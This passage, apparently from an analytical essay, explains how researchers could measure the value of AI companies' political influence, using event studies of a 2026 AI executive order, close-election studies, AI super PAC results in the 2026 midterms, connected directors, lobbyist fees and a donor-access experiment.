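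Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. Trump called off the ceremony hours before it was due to start. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of" the order and did not want to endanger the US lead over China.

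Accounts of why Trump postponed the order differ. Semafor's sources said Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House to postpone it, and that OpenAI had supported the order. A source told Axios the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Others said several chief executives could not attend the signing, according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order*. If Trump would have postponed the order anyway, the gain from the phone calls was zero.

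On June 2 Trump signed a very similar order. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found that the testing period had fallen from 90 days to 30. Both versions ruled out mandatory licensing. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, called the signed order "a minor win" for the industry, though some industry officials had wanted a limit of 14 days. If the opponents' calls caused the change, they gained a 12-day delay and a testing period 60 days shorter.

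An event study would look for a rise in the shares of companies that expected the order to cost them money. Few shares fit:

| Company | Link to the order | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg spoke with Trump before the cancellation | The only listed developer whose chief executive reportedly opposed the order |
| SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company xAI | Musk spoke with Trump | Its shares were not yet trading |
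| Tesla | Musk runs it | Most of its value comes from other businesses |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Both favoured voluntary testing | Unlisted |
| Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon | They develop AI models and own stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic | They could gain through one business and lose through the other |
| Nvidia | It sells chips to AI developers | It had reported results the evening before |

The remaining comparison is between Meta and the average of Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon. If each stock has daily noise of 2 percent and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, Meta's return would have to exceed that average by about 3.2 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. If cancelling the order helped all four companies equally, the expected difference would be zero.

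The likely effect is also tiny. Suppose the order would have cost a $1 trillion company $2 billion, and investors lowered their estimate of the chance of a signing only from 90 to 60 percent because Trump had merely postponed it. The company's value would rise by 30 percent of $2 billion, or $600 million. That is 0.06 percent of its value and one sixty-fifth of the $39 billion threshold. The cancellation would show up in one day's price only if the order would have cost the company $130 billion, which is hard to believe of a voluntary testing scheme.

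Investors also had other news to consider that day. Nvidia's results and SpaceX's prospectus for its stock market listing had come out the evening before, according to *After Hours Report* (2026). Investors reacted badly to Nvidia's and Walmart's results, and oil prices and Treasury yields swung early in the day, according to Kiplinger's *Stocks Are Choppy After Nvidia Earnings*. The S&P 500 closed 0.2 percent higher.

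Using prices from a shorter window would remove much of this noise. If noise builds up evenly over the trading day, its standard deviation over half an hour is about 0.55 percent, and the threshold for one company falls to 1.1 percent, or $11 billion. The researcher would need to know the minute when the first news report reached investors.

The signing provides a second test, because it should partly reverse any gain from the cancellation. Trump signed in private, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) appeared at 1:28 pm, during trading hours. Averaging the two events, with the sign of the second reversed, lowers the one-day threshold from 3.9 to 2.8 percent. But the signed order was milder, so the reversal should be smaller than the original gain.

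Even a clear jump in Meta's shares would show only what the cancellation was worth. It would not show what the phone calls achieved, whether they amounted to regulatory capture, or what the rate of return was. A chief executive who spends less than 20 percent of his time lobbying does not count as a lobbyist, so a lobbying report need not mention his call to the president.

### Companies without a share price

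OpenAI and Anthropic have no daily share price, and none of the substitutes is as good. Private companies get a new valuation when they raise money, but funding rounds are months apart, and each valuation reflects everything that has happened since the last one. Employees and early investors sometimes sell shares privately, but those sales are infrequent, and the latest price can be weeks old when an event happens.

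A listed company that owns part of a private AI company has a daily share price, but the effect of a political decision on that price is diluted. For example, a listed company worth $3 trillion might own a quarter of a private AI company worth $800 billion. If a political decision raises the private company's value by 10 percent, the stake gains $20 billion. That is 0.7 percent of the listed company's value, less than a fifth of the 3.9 percent threshold.

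SpaceX was about to start trading on June 12, according to a *Fortune* report that day, so researchers can now apply the method to one of the companies that develop the most advanced models. But a new listing has no price history. A 120-day window starting in mid-June would not be complete until early December 2026, and a share's first weeks of trading are a poor guide to how it normally moves.

The calculation also requires an estimate of how likely investors thought Trump was to sign the order and how far that likelihood fell on May 21. Prediction market odds on whether he would sign by a certain date can help with this estimate, but they would not measure what the order was worth to anyone.

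For unlisted companies, it may be better to estimate the gain directly. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. If a new model raised that by 10 percent, each day of delay would cost $18.5 million in revenue, and cutting the testing period from 90 days to 30 would save up to $1.1 billion per model. The true saving is probably much lower because testing is voluntary, a developer can prepare a release while the government tests the model, and some customers would only postpone their purchases. The 10 percent is a guess, but a researcher could replace it with the rise in revenue after the company's earlier releases.

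## Comparing winners and losers of close elections

A company chooses which candidates to fund, but it cannot control who wins a race decided by a few hundred votes. Companies that gave to the narrow winner should therefore resemble companies that gave to the narrow loser in everything except the result. If their share prices or contracts then diverge, the likely cause is that only one group has an ally in office. This close-election design, which statisticians call a regression discontinuity, removes much of the selection bias that made the 2024 results hard to interpret.

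A special election in New York's 20th congressional district in March 2009 shows how little can separate the two groups. The Democrat, Scott Murphy, beat the Republican, Jim Tedisco, by 726 votes. The outcome depended on how many absentee ballots arrived on time, which had nothing to do with the business prospects of either candidate's donors.

### Choosing the margin and measuring the jump

The researcher first chooses what margin counts as close. *Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2013) uses five percentage points, so a race that finished 52.5 to 47.5 just qualifies. The median federal election between 1998 and 2010 had a margin of 33 points, and only about 6 percent finished within five. A narrower margin makes the result more random but leaves fewer races to study. To check the choice, Akey tested whether the winner's share of the money raised predicted the margin of victory.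 It did not for races within five points but did at around eight points, which suggests that informed observers could have predicted many of the results at the wider margin.

Even in races decided by five points or less, candidates who win by four may differ from those who win by one. The researcher therefore fits one line to the donors of winners and another to the donors of losers, and measures the gap between the lines at a margin of zero. In this hypothetical example, the gap is much smaller than the difference between the two groups' averages.

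| Result for the company's candidate | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|
| Won by 4 points | +1.1% |
| Won by 2 points | +0.9% |
| Lost by 2 points | −0.3% |
| Lost by 4 points | −0.5% |

Returns averaged +1.0 percent for donors to winners and −0.4 percent for donors to losers, a difference of 1.4 points. But returns rise by 0.1 points for each point of margin on both sides, so the estimated returns at a margin of zero are +0.7 percent for donors to winners and −0.1 percent for donors to losers. The estimated value of winning is the difference between these two figures, 0.8 points.

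The design also eases the problem of what investors expected. Suppose an ally in office is worth V to a company, and investors gave the eventual winner a chance p. Donors to the winner gain (1 − p) × V, as with any partly expected news. Donors to the loser had a chance of 1 − p in their price and lose all of it, so they fall by the same amount:

gap = 2 × (1 − p) × V

The gap equals V when the odds are even, but a close count does not guarantee even odds. If the winner had only a 30 percent chance, the gap is 1.4 times V. Over many races with odds of 70 to 30, the gap averages 0.84 times V, so the error is tolerable.

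A study should check that the two groups of donors were similar in size, debt and profit before the election and gave similar sums. It should also check that the gap remains when the margin is narrowed or any single race is dropped, and that it disappears in races that were not close, where investors already knew the result.

Even when every check succeeds, the vote count randomises who wins but not who gave to whom. As with Jeffords's switch, the gap therefore measures the value of a friendly winner, which may exceed the return on the gift.

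### Large gains in 13 special elections

Most congressional elections happen on one day, often along with a change in which party controls a chamber, so it is hard to link a change in share price to the result for one seat. Akey used special elections, which fill seats vacated mid-term and are held on scattered dates. Of the 67 between 1998 and 2010, 13 finished within five points. The sample has 97 listed companies and 258 cases of a company backing a candidate in one of those races. The main comparison excludes 24 cases in which the company backed both sides, leaving 234.

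Donors to winners outperformed donors to losers by 1.7 to 6.8 percent of company value, depending on the curve fitted and whether the window ended one or five days after the election. For a $1 billion company, that is $17 million to $68 million. Dividing that difference by $10,000, the most a PAC can give one candidate, would give a return of $1,700 to $6,800 per dollar if taken literally.

Akey doesn't believe that return either, and interprets a contribution as a sign of a relationship that costs far more to maintain. Companies spent $19 on lobbying for every dollar they gave to sitting members of Congress. Adding $190,000 of lobbying to the $10,000 lowers the return to between $85 and $340 per dollar, which is still very large.

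The checks mostly support the result. Donors to winners and losers looked alike beforehand, the gap was similar at a three-point margin, and companies that had backed both candidates saw no significant change. There was no gap in a much larger sample of 1,091 cases from special elections that were not close.

Thirteen elections are still very few. Each supplies a single margin, so the curve on each side is fitted to only 13 points, and the choice of curve is one reason the estimate varies by a factor of four. The formula above also implies that winners' donors should rise as much as losers' donors fall, but most of Akey's gap came from the losers' donors falling. Noise or an unrelated event that hurt those donors could explain this.

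By a rough calculation, the daily noise of 2 percent assumed earlier adds up to 5.3 percent over seven days. Comparing two groups of 117 gives a standard error of 0.7 percent, and fitting a separate line on each side of the cutoff doubles it to about 1.4 percent. The true gap would have to be almost 4 percent for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the true gap were 0.3 percent, the study would find a statistically significant gap only about 5 percent of the time, and any significant estimate would be at least nine times the size of the true gap.

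### No gain in thousands of races

Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch instead gathered as many elections as they could. *Quid Pro Quo? Corporate Returns to Campaign Contributions* (2020), which they described in a research brief for the Cato Institute, linked almost 3,000 companies to races for Congress, governor and state legislatures over three decades. In close races, shares of companies that had backed the winner did no better than shares of companies that had backed the loser. The same was true when they looked separately at Senate races, governors' races, small companies, large companies, and elections before and after *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that freed companies to spend on elections independently of candidates.

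Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017) reports an average gain of 0.05 percent, which was not statistically significant. Fowler and colleagues could rule out any gain above 0.3 percent. That implies a standard error of about 0.13 percent, roughly a tenth of the standard error estimated above for Akey's design.

| | Akey | Fowler and colleagues |
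|---|---|---|
| Races | 13 close special elections, 1998–2010 | Close races among 18,744, 1980–2010 |
| Companies | 97 | Nearly 3,000 |
| Window | One day before to one or five days after | A few days after the election |
| Gain from an ally's victory | 1.7% to 6.8% | 0.05%, not significant |
| Smallest gain the study could reliably detect | About 4% | About 0.4% |

They also ran a second test, because close races leave out powerful committee chairs who always win easily. Using daily odds from InTrade, a betting market, for 119 Senate races between 2004 and 2010, they found that a company's shares did not rise when its candidate's chances improved. This test covers a wider set of races, but it still leaves out chairs with safe seats, because their odds barely move.

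Akey's lowest estimate is more than five times the highest gain that Fowler and colleagues consider possible, so they cannot both be right about the average race. The effect of a single race is easier to measure in a special election, because a company may back dozens of candidates in a general election and its shares respond to all the results at once. But Fowler and colleagues have enough races to average out that noise, so their study is the better guide to the typical gain, and Akey's figure is probably too high.

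Akey also found gains in general elections. They were larger for indirect ties, where a company funds a senior politician who passes money to a colleague in a close race. A one-standard-deviation increase in indirect ties raised abnormal returns by 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points for direct gifts. If the senior politician controls the favour, a study that counts only gifts to the candidates will miss it.

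A null result on company value is compatible with a high rate of return on donations. The median company in the large study was worth about $1 billion and gave $3,750 per election cycle. A gain of 0.05 percent in value would be $500,000, or $133 for every dollar donated. At the 0.3 percent ceiling, the gain would be $3 million, or $800 for every dollar. The study does rule out a large effect on a company's value from having one more friendly official.

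We can't learn much about AI companies' political spending from either study. Akey left out super PACs, and the other study's data end in 2010, the year super PACs appeared. This matters because a legislator who ignores a $3,750 gift may still worry a great deal about an $8 million advertising campaign. The Public Affairs Council, a trade body for corporate PACs, welcomes the null result in its article *No PAC Money Quid Pro Quo* but concedes that data from after *Citizens United* are limited.

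### Contracts and grants

A government contract can be worth many times a donation and still be far too small to move the company's share price. Several researchers have therefore kept the close-election comparison but measured government payments instead of share prices.

Boas, Hidalgo and Richardson (2011), in *The Spoils of Victory*, compared candidates who barely won and barely lost seats in the lower house of Brazil's Congress in 2006. Brazil was a likely place to find an effect because companies could donate up to 2 percent of their revenue directly to candidates, and legislators could write construction projects into the federal budget. Companies supplied 56.5 percent of the money that lower-house candidates raised. In a scandal that broke in 1993, documents from one construction company listed a fee of 3 percent of each approved project for the budget committee's most powerful member.

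When a candidate of the governing Workers' Party narrowly won, public-works companies that had funded the campaign received an extra 147,000 reais ($78,400) in federal contracts. That was 8.5 times what they had given, though the figure is at least 14 times in the version of the study published later. Donors to other parties, including the president's allies in Congress, had no detectable gain.

These multiples measure revenue, and the profit is much smaller. To recover its gift, a company needs a profit margin of about 12 percent if the contracts are worth 8.5 times the gift, and about 7 percent if they are worth 14 times. Because a candidate in an even race loses half the time, a donor needs twice those margins to break even on average. Companies that win rigged bids may well earn that much. But the result covers one industry and one party, and testing enough combinations will produce one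 that looks significant by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here, though, because Brazilian legislators have budget powers.

*Political Connections, Allocation of Stimulus Spending, and the Jobs Multiplier* (2021), by Choi, Penciakova and Saffie, links campaign gifts in US state legislative elections to the grants that companies later received under the 2009 stimulus law. Companies with ties to narrow winners were 38 percent more likely to get a grant than those with ties to narrow losers. For example, if 5 in 100 companies with ties to narrow losers got a grant, about 7 in 100 with ties to narrow winners would. The expected gain is that two-point difference multiplied by the profit on a typical grant. For a grant that yields $500,000 of profit, the expected gain would be about $10,000, enough to repay a small gift several times over but too small to detect in the share price of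 a $1 billion company.

### The AI networks in the 2026 midterms

A win for one of the two AI super PAC networks can be a loss for the other because they disagree about state AI laws. Leading the Future wants Congress to override those laws, while Public First Action, the non-profit linked to Public First, opposes freezing them unless adequate federal safeguards replace them. Anthropic pledged the non-profit $20 million in February 2026, according to WYSU (2026). White, who runs the tracker behind the $79 million total, told the station that the rivalry mirrors the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic.

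Sledge reports that the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. If we subtract that and Leading the Future's $10 million for the general election from the tracker's $79 million, around $18 million remains for Public First's general election campaign and all the smaller AI groups. Stan reports that Leading the Future began with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. If both figures are right, about $80 million left its accounts, as much as the tracker counts for every AI group in every congressional race. Some of the $100 million may have been pledges that never arrived, and some may have gone to staff, polling or vendors whom the super PACs did not identify.

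Meta funds its own groups, which concentrate on state elections. The $79 million covers only the US House and Senate, so a full count would also require each state's filings. In California, at least nine Democrats backed by tech companies won seats in the legislature, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026). That count includes candidates backed by any tech company, not just Meta.

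Sataua (2026) collected results from the closest congressional races the morning after the vote in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. The table combines these results with figures from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. American Mission and Think Big belong to Leading the Future, and Defending Our Values belongs to Public First.

| Race | AI money | Result |
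|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (R), from American Mission and a pro-data-centre group | Graham lost by 4.4 points |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Buckhout (R) in the primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her later, from a group that wants stronger AI rules | Buckhout lost by 3.3 points |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Flint (R), from American Mission | Flint lost by 5.8 points |
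| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Moskowitz (D), from Think Big; $857,000 for Singer (R), from Defending Our Values | Moskowitz won by 5.1 points |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Ricketts (R), from Defending Our Values | Ricketts won by 6.6 points |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Evans (R), from Public First | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Marques (R) in the primary, from Public First | Marques lost the general election |

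Leading the Future's side won one of its four races in the table, and Public First's side won two of four. In Florida, the two groups backed opposing candidates.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives an early count that combines crypto and AI money. Of the 12 competitive races with a result on November 4, the side with the industries' money had lost nine, won two and had a mixed result in one. Four races were still open. Flint then conceded in Montana, and the crypto-backed Republican Bill Huizenga lost in Michigan's 4th District, which raises the total to 11 losses in 14 races. The industries therefore lost at least 11 of 16, whatever the results of the two remaining races in Arizona and California.

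The dollar totals are worse evidence than the count. White reports $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side, but about $64 million of the losing total is crypto money from one race, the Ohio Senate election that Sherrod Brown won, and provides almost no evidence about AI.

### What the win rates leave out

Party explains most of these results. Democrats won control of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), and most of the losing candidates with AI money were Republicans. *Did the money win?* (PaidForPolitics, 2026), which scores outside spending in every congressional race, found that 44 percent of $3.2 billion in general election money backed winners. That share was 3 or 4 percent for the largest Republican groups and 100 percent for the main Democratic Senate group. A Republican candidate's defeat is therefore weak evidence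 that AI money was wasted or that it put voters off.

Support from the AI industry may have put some voters off. Annie Andrews, who won in South Carolina, called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and one advert attacked Buckhout for accepting help from an AI super PAC. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with paid messages about holding the tech industry to account, compared with two adverts between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big tech companies, and candidates also choose popular messages when they expect to win, so the count can't show that the message won votes.

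Safe seats inflate win rates. A spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto network, said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races where they were the clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million had backed losers.

The Bores primary in New York shows that even a victory can have no clear value. By Sledge's count, the networks spent $21.3 million for and against Alex Bores, or 42 percent of their primary spending. Sataua's figures for the two sides add up to about $23 million. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, supports a moratorium on data centres, which Bores did not, according to a press article that the advocacy group Encode reposted. In that article Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser,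 suggested that Lasher could harm the industry's priorities more and that it would not be crazy to argue the network should have backed Bores. If he is right, its donors paid $8.1 million for a result that was worse for them than a Bores win. The attacks may not have hurt Bores either, since *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) argues that he gained support after they began.

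The close-election design would not produce a rate of return for these races. Of the races in the table with a known margin, only those in South Carolina and North Carolina finished within five points, and AI groups spent on both sides in North Carolina. If money raised a candidate's chances in a close race from 50 to 60 percent, a researcher would need about 190 such races to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

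A few people and companies paid for both networks, so there are no groups of donors to compare, and more close races would not add donors. Akey's method cannot be used either, because the main donors' companies had no listed shares on election night. Free riders, including developers who gave to the other side, would also share in any gain.

The adverts further weaken the link between the result and AI policy. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes a Leading the Future advert that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's movement, while another advert called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". A candidate who wins with such help need not have promised voters anything about AI, but she knows who paid for the adverts, and that may influence her later votes.

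### Threats that never turn into spending

Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, writes that the AI networks aim to block state rules and punish lawmakers who push them. Lawmakers who give in to such a threat never appear in the spending record, so evidence that the threat worked has to come from their votes.

A small reserve can frighten many people because nobody knows who will be targeted next. Leading the Future had $34 million in late October, enough for four campaigns the size of the one against Bores. Suppose each campaign cuts its target's chance of re-election by 20 percentage points, and the network picks its targets at random from the members who defy it.

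| Members who defy the network | Chance that each is a target | Expected loss of re-election chances |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 2 points |
| 16 | 25% | 5 points |
| 8 | 50% | 10 points |
| 4 | 100% | 20 points |

A member who would accept a 5-point risk for a principle votes freely if at least 15 others do, and gives in if fewer do. The same reserve can therefore control Congress or achieve nothing, depending on what members expect each other to do. Visible attacks matter mainly because they shape those expectations.

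The crypto industry made its threat openly. After Brown lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake took credit, and Coinbase's chief executive said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Brown's return in 2026, despite $64 million of crypto money spent against him, should weaken the threat, as White expects. But the network still has money. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* that crypto PACs had spent just over $170 million of about $260 million.

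Rewards can work in the same way. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, found that crypto groups had spent almost the same amount, about $150,000, on each of 26 seats. Races differ in cost and closeness, so equal spending makes little sense as a way to win them. It looks more like a fixed payment for loyalty, and other members can see it.

To test for deterrence, a researcher can compare members' votes before and after an event that changed how threatening the network looked. For Leading the Future, suitable events are its launch in August 2025, Bores's defeat on June 23, 2026, and the poor results of November 3. The researcher also needs a comparison group of members whom the threat can't reach. Members who are retiring from politics are the obvious choice, because they aren't seeking re-election.

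Suppose 60 percent of 100 members who face re-election voted for AI safeguards before June 23, and 45 percent did afterwards. Among 50 retiring members, support fell from 50 to 48 percent. Support fell by 15 points in the first group and 2 in the second, so the estimated effect of the threat is a 13-point drop. If each member's two votes are independent, the standard error is about 12 points, and the estimate is too imprecise to show an effect. If the votes are strongly correlated (0.7), as they should be for the same person on the same subject, the standard error is 6.7 points, and the estimate is just short of statistical significance. Using several votes from each side of the date would reduce the standard error further.

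Using both 2026 events makes the test more convincing. If fear moved members towards the industry after June, that effect should have weakened after November, and votes on unrelated subjects should not have changed at either date. A trend in public opinion about AI would be unlikely to reverse at the same time.

Public First complicates the test because it might spend against members who help to block state AI laws, and its threat could cancel out the opposing network's. The researcher therefore has to estimate how likely each network was to enter each member's race, perhaps from the network's past targets and the closeness of the district.

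Floor votes also miss cases where fear affects a bill before it reaches the floor. If a committee chair never schedules a bill, there is no vote to study, and a bill that party leaders soften beforehand may pass easily. Congress publishes a more detailed record, the dates when each member joins or leaves a bill as a co-sponsor. A fall in new co-sponsors after June 23 would be a warning sign.

State legislatures provide more data because super PACs on both sides of the AI debate have also spent on state races, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026). Fifty legislatures vote on similar bills, so a researcher could compare states the super PACs entered with states they didn't over the same months. However, the super PACs probably chose the states where AI bills were most likely to pass, which would skew the comparison. Comparing members who have safe seats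 with members of the same legislature who don't would avoid that problem. In Congress, any vote on preemption after the new members take their seats in January 2027 would add an observation after the November defeats.

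## Measuring the value of connected directors, former officials and access

AI companies also reach government by appointing former officials as directors, hiring former congressional staff as lobbyists and sending their chief executives to see the president. Researchers have used share prices, lobbying fees and a field experiment to estimate the value of such ties, though almost always outside the AI industry.

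### Coding a company's connections

Goldman, Rocholl and So (2009), in *Do Politically Connected Boards Affect Firm Value?*, looked up the political careers of S&P 500 directors by hand and sorted the companies by party. They classed a company as Republican if at least one director had past ties to that party and none had ties to the Democrats, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Political "Connections"*, a trade-press account. They used the reverse rule for Democratic companies. Companies with ties to both parties got neither label.

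Researchers have to finish deciding which companies count as connected before they look at share prices, because many ties are a matter of judgement. Suppose politics has no effect on eight companies, but after an election four happen to rise 2 percent and four happen to fall 2 percent. A researcher who has seen these price changes looks harder for ties at the companies that rose, and finds one at three of them but at only one of the companies that fell. The four "connected" companies then average +1 percent and the other four −1 percent, a gap of 2 points that comes entirely from the uneven search.

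The researcher also needs a shock, an event that suddenly changes the value of the tie and is unrelated to the company's own business. This can be a close election or an official's unexpected appointment, death or departure. The estimate is the abnormal return of the connected companies minus that of similar unconnected companies in the same industry.

### Boards and the 2000 election

The 2000 presidential election was a good natural experiment because the race was very close and the courts did not settle it until December. Seven days after the vote, shares of the Republican companies had risen by nearly 3 percent and shares of the Democratic ones had fallen by nearly 3 percent. On December 8, when a Florida court ordered a recount that seemed to favour the Democrats, the Democratic companies gained 1.45 percent and the Republican companies lost 1.26 percent. On December 13, the day after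 the US Supreme Court stopped the recount, the Democratic companies lost 1.63 percent and the Republican companies gained 0.32 percent.

These reversals make a slow trend an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out industry differences, which were also the problem with the 2024 studies. *The value of connections in turbulent times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) estimates the gap between the two groups at 3 to 5 percent, less than the raw difference of almost 6 points.

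Even 3 percent of a company's value is a lot to attribute to one director. For a $10 billion company, that is $300 million, a thousand times the annual pay of a director who earns $300,000. Having a former official on the board is more likely a sign of the company's wider relationship with the party, which is how Akey interpreted campaign gifts.

Goldman and colleagues also found that a company's shares tended to rise when it nominated a politically connected director, whichever party held power. This is weaker evidence, since companies choose whom to appoint and when. Boards may also want former politicians for qualities they would have had without holding office. Luechinger, Schelker and Schmid (2025), in *Do Firms Hire Politicians as Directors?*, found more politicians on Swiss company boards between 1931 and 2015 than chance would explain. But narrowly winning a seat in the federal parliament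 had little effect on whether a candidate became a director, so holding office explains at most a small part of the excess.

The effect was much weaker in Germany. *Do Election Results Affect the Value of Politically Connected Firms?* (Janssen, 2014) applied the American method to 160 listed companies and found that the 2005 election result had little effect on the value of connected ones. Janssen suggests that the cause is the German supervisory board, which advises and monitors managers but does not run the company. The coalition that followed the election may explain as much, because the two largest parties governed together and former politicians from both kept their connections in government.

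### Ties to Geithner and ties to Cheney

On Friday, November 21, 2008, an hour before the stock market closed, news leaked that Barack Obama would nominate Timothy Geithner as Treasury Secretary. Geithner was then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a job that had brought him into regular contact with some financial companies but not others. Acemoglu and colleagues counted each company's meetings with him in his official diary from January 2007, and the seats its executives and directors shared with him on the boards of non-profits and business groups. As a cruder measure, they noted which companies were headquartered in New York City.

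Connected companies gained about 6 percent relative to other financial companies after the first full trading day, and about 12 percent after ten. They lost value in January 2009, when unexpected tax problems threatened Geithner's confirmation.

Over the weekend after the leak, the government bailed out Citigroup, which had 34 meetings with Geithner, more than any other company. This complicated the analysis, so the researchers dropped the tenth of companies whose shares moved most closely with Citigroup's. That removed the largest banks and left only 12 companies with a meeting in Geithner's diary.

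For each of the 12 connected companies, the researchers built a synthetic match, a weighted mix of unconnected companies whose combined shares had moved like the company's own over 250 earlier trading days. They measured the effect as the difference in returns between the company and its match. To see what differences could arise by chance, they repeated the calculation for 5,000 random groups of unconnected companies. By the end of the first full trading day, the connected companies had gained 6.0 percent relative to their matches, while 95 percent of the random groups had effects between −6.8 and +3.6 percent.

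This check was necessary because standard regressions produce too many false positives when share prices move together. On 100 trading days without major Geithner news, a standard regression showed a significant "Geithner effect" on 17, compared with about five expected by chance. The synthetic comparison showed one on five days.

A sample of 12 is small, and the effect over the same period was no longer significant when the researchers used median regressions, which limit the influence of a few extreme companies. The diary also covers the worst months of the crisis, when companies in trouble had more reason to see Geithner, but the effect remained when the researchers counted only meetings from 2007.

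Ties to Vice President Dick Cheney, by contrast, appear to have been worth nothing. *Estimating the value of connections to Vice-President Cheney*, by Fisman, Fisman and colleagues, identified companies linked to him through corporate boards and studied how their share prices reacted to news of his heart attacks. The study also looked at his selection as running mate, the odds of a Bush victory in 2000 and the likelihood of war in Iraq, according to a blog summary, *The Value of Connections to Dick Cheney* (2008). Acemoglu and colleagues quote the study's conclusion that the value was "precisely estimated as zero" in every case.

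Both results can be right, because a connection to an official is worth most when the official can make large decisions quickly and with few constraints. Congress had created a $700 billion rescue fund in October 2008, and the Treasury chose which banks received capital using criteria few outsiders understood. Acemoglu and colleagues think investors expected Geithner to take calls from people he knew and to hire some of them. They don't suggest that he sold favours. Companies connected to three other recent Treasury Secretaries gained nothing when those men were nominated, and Goldman Sachs's shares fell when its chief executive, Henry Paulson, was nominated in 2006.

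Fisman and colleagues interpret the zero estimate for the value of ties to Cheney as a sign that American institutions limit what companies can gain from personal ties. Raymond Fisman had earlier found that such ties were valuable in Indonesia. *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* used rumours about President Suharto's health as shocks to those ties, which accounted for an average of 23 percent of connected companies' value, according to Acemoglu and colleagues.

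A study can also miss a valuable tie if the shock it uses is weak. If a heart attack makes an official 10 percentage points more likely to leave office, and the tie is worth 3 percent of a company's value, the shares should fall by only 0.3 percent. But Cheney's selection as running mate was a much bigger change, so weak shocks can't explain all of the null results.

Public scrutiny can make a political tie worthless or even harmful to a company. Do, Lee and Nguyen found in *Political Connections and Firm Value* that companies whose directors had social ties to a narrowly elected state governor gained 3.89 percent, and more in corrupt states. A similar study of Congress, *Power, Scrutiny, and Congressmen's Favoritism for Friends' Firms*, found that companies tied to a narrow winner's former classmates lost 3.2 percent within a week. Its explanation is that higher office brings closer scrutiny,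 which makes it harder to help friends. In Germany, according to a study Janssen cites, companies connected to members of the federal parliament outperformed others in 2006 but not in 2007, when a new law made members disclose their outside income.

It is hard to say which of these cases AI most resembles. A few officials can change an executive order or an export control within days, which makes connections to them valuable, as connections to Geithner were. But journalists and rival companies watch AI policy closely, so open favours are risky.

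### What clients pay former staff for

Lobbying fees show the price of a contact more directly. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, followed lobbyists who had once worked in a US senator's office. When the senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell 24 percent. An earlier draft put the loss at around $177,000, which implies revenue of roughly $740,000 before the senator left.

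The timing suggests that clients had paid for the lobbyist's contact with the senator, since the lobbyist's knowledge of a subject did not change on the day the senator left. Revenue dropped at once, had not been falling beforehand, and did not recover. A senator's exit might come with other changes, such as a swing against the party, but revenue also dropped after a small group of unexpected exits, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010).

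Clients pay lobbyists for expertise as well as connections. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014), which found that lobbyists follow politicians to new committees, also identified a group of experts whom politicians of both parties listen to. But it found that lobbyists earned a more consistent premium for connections than for expertise.

A fee reflects what clients expected to gain, which may be more or less than they got. A company that pays an extra $177,000 for a former staffer presumably thinks the contact is worth at least that much, but it can't observe what would have happened without the contact either.

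The same test will soon be possible for AI lobbying. Lindsey Graham's narrow defeat in South Carolina was hard to predict, which makes it suitable for this test. A researcher could list the lobbyists who once worked for him and have AI clients, then compare their fees in 2027 with those of lobbyists tied to senators who kept their seats. If the 24 percent figure holds, a former Graham aide who brought in $500,000 a year from AI companies would lose about $120,000. Lobbying reports give one fee per client without dividing it among lobbyists, so the researcher would have to split each fee and show that the result doesn't depend on the method used.

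One of the lobbyists on the Microsoft report discussed earlier used to work for Mitch McConnell, who retires in January 2027. McConnell's retirement is a less useful shock because he announced it almost two years ahead, which gave clients plenty of time to adjust.

### Do donors get meetings?

An experiment can show whether officials treat people differently, which share prices and fees cannot. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 members of the House of Representatives for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. The people who would attend were all local CREDO members who had given to political campaigns. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, randomly assigned 64 offices to receive emails that called them donors and the other 127 to receive emails that called them constituents.

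| Most senior person who met the group | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
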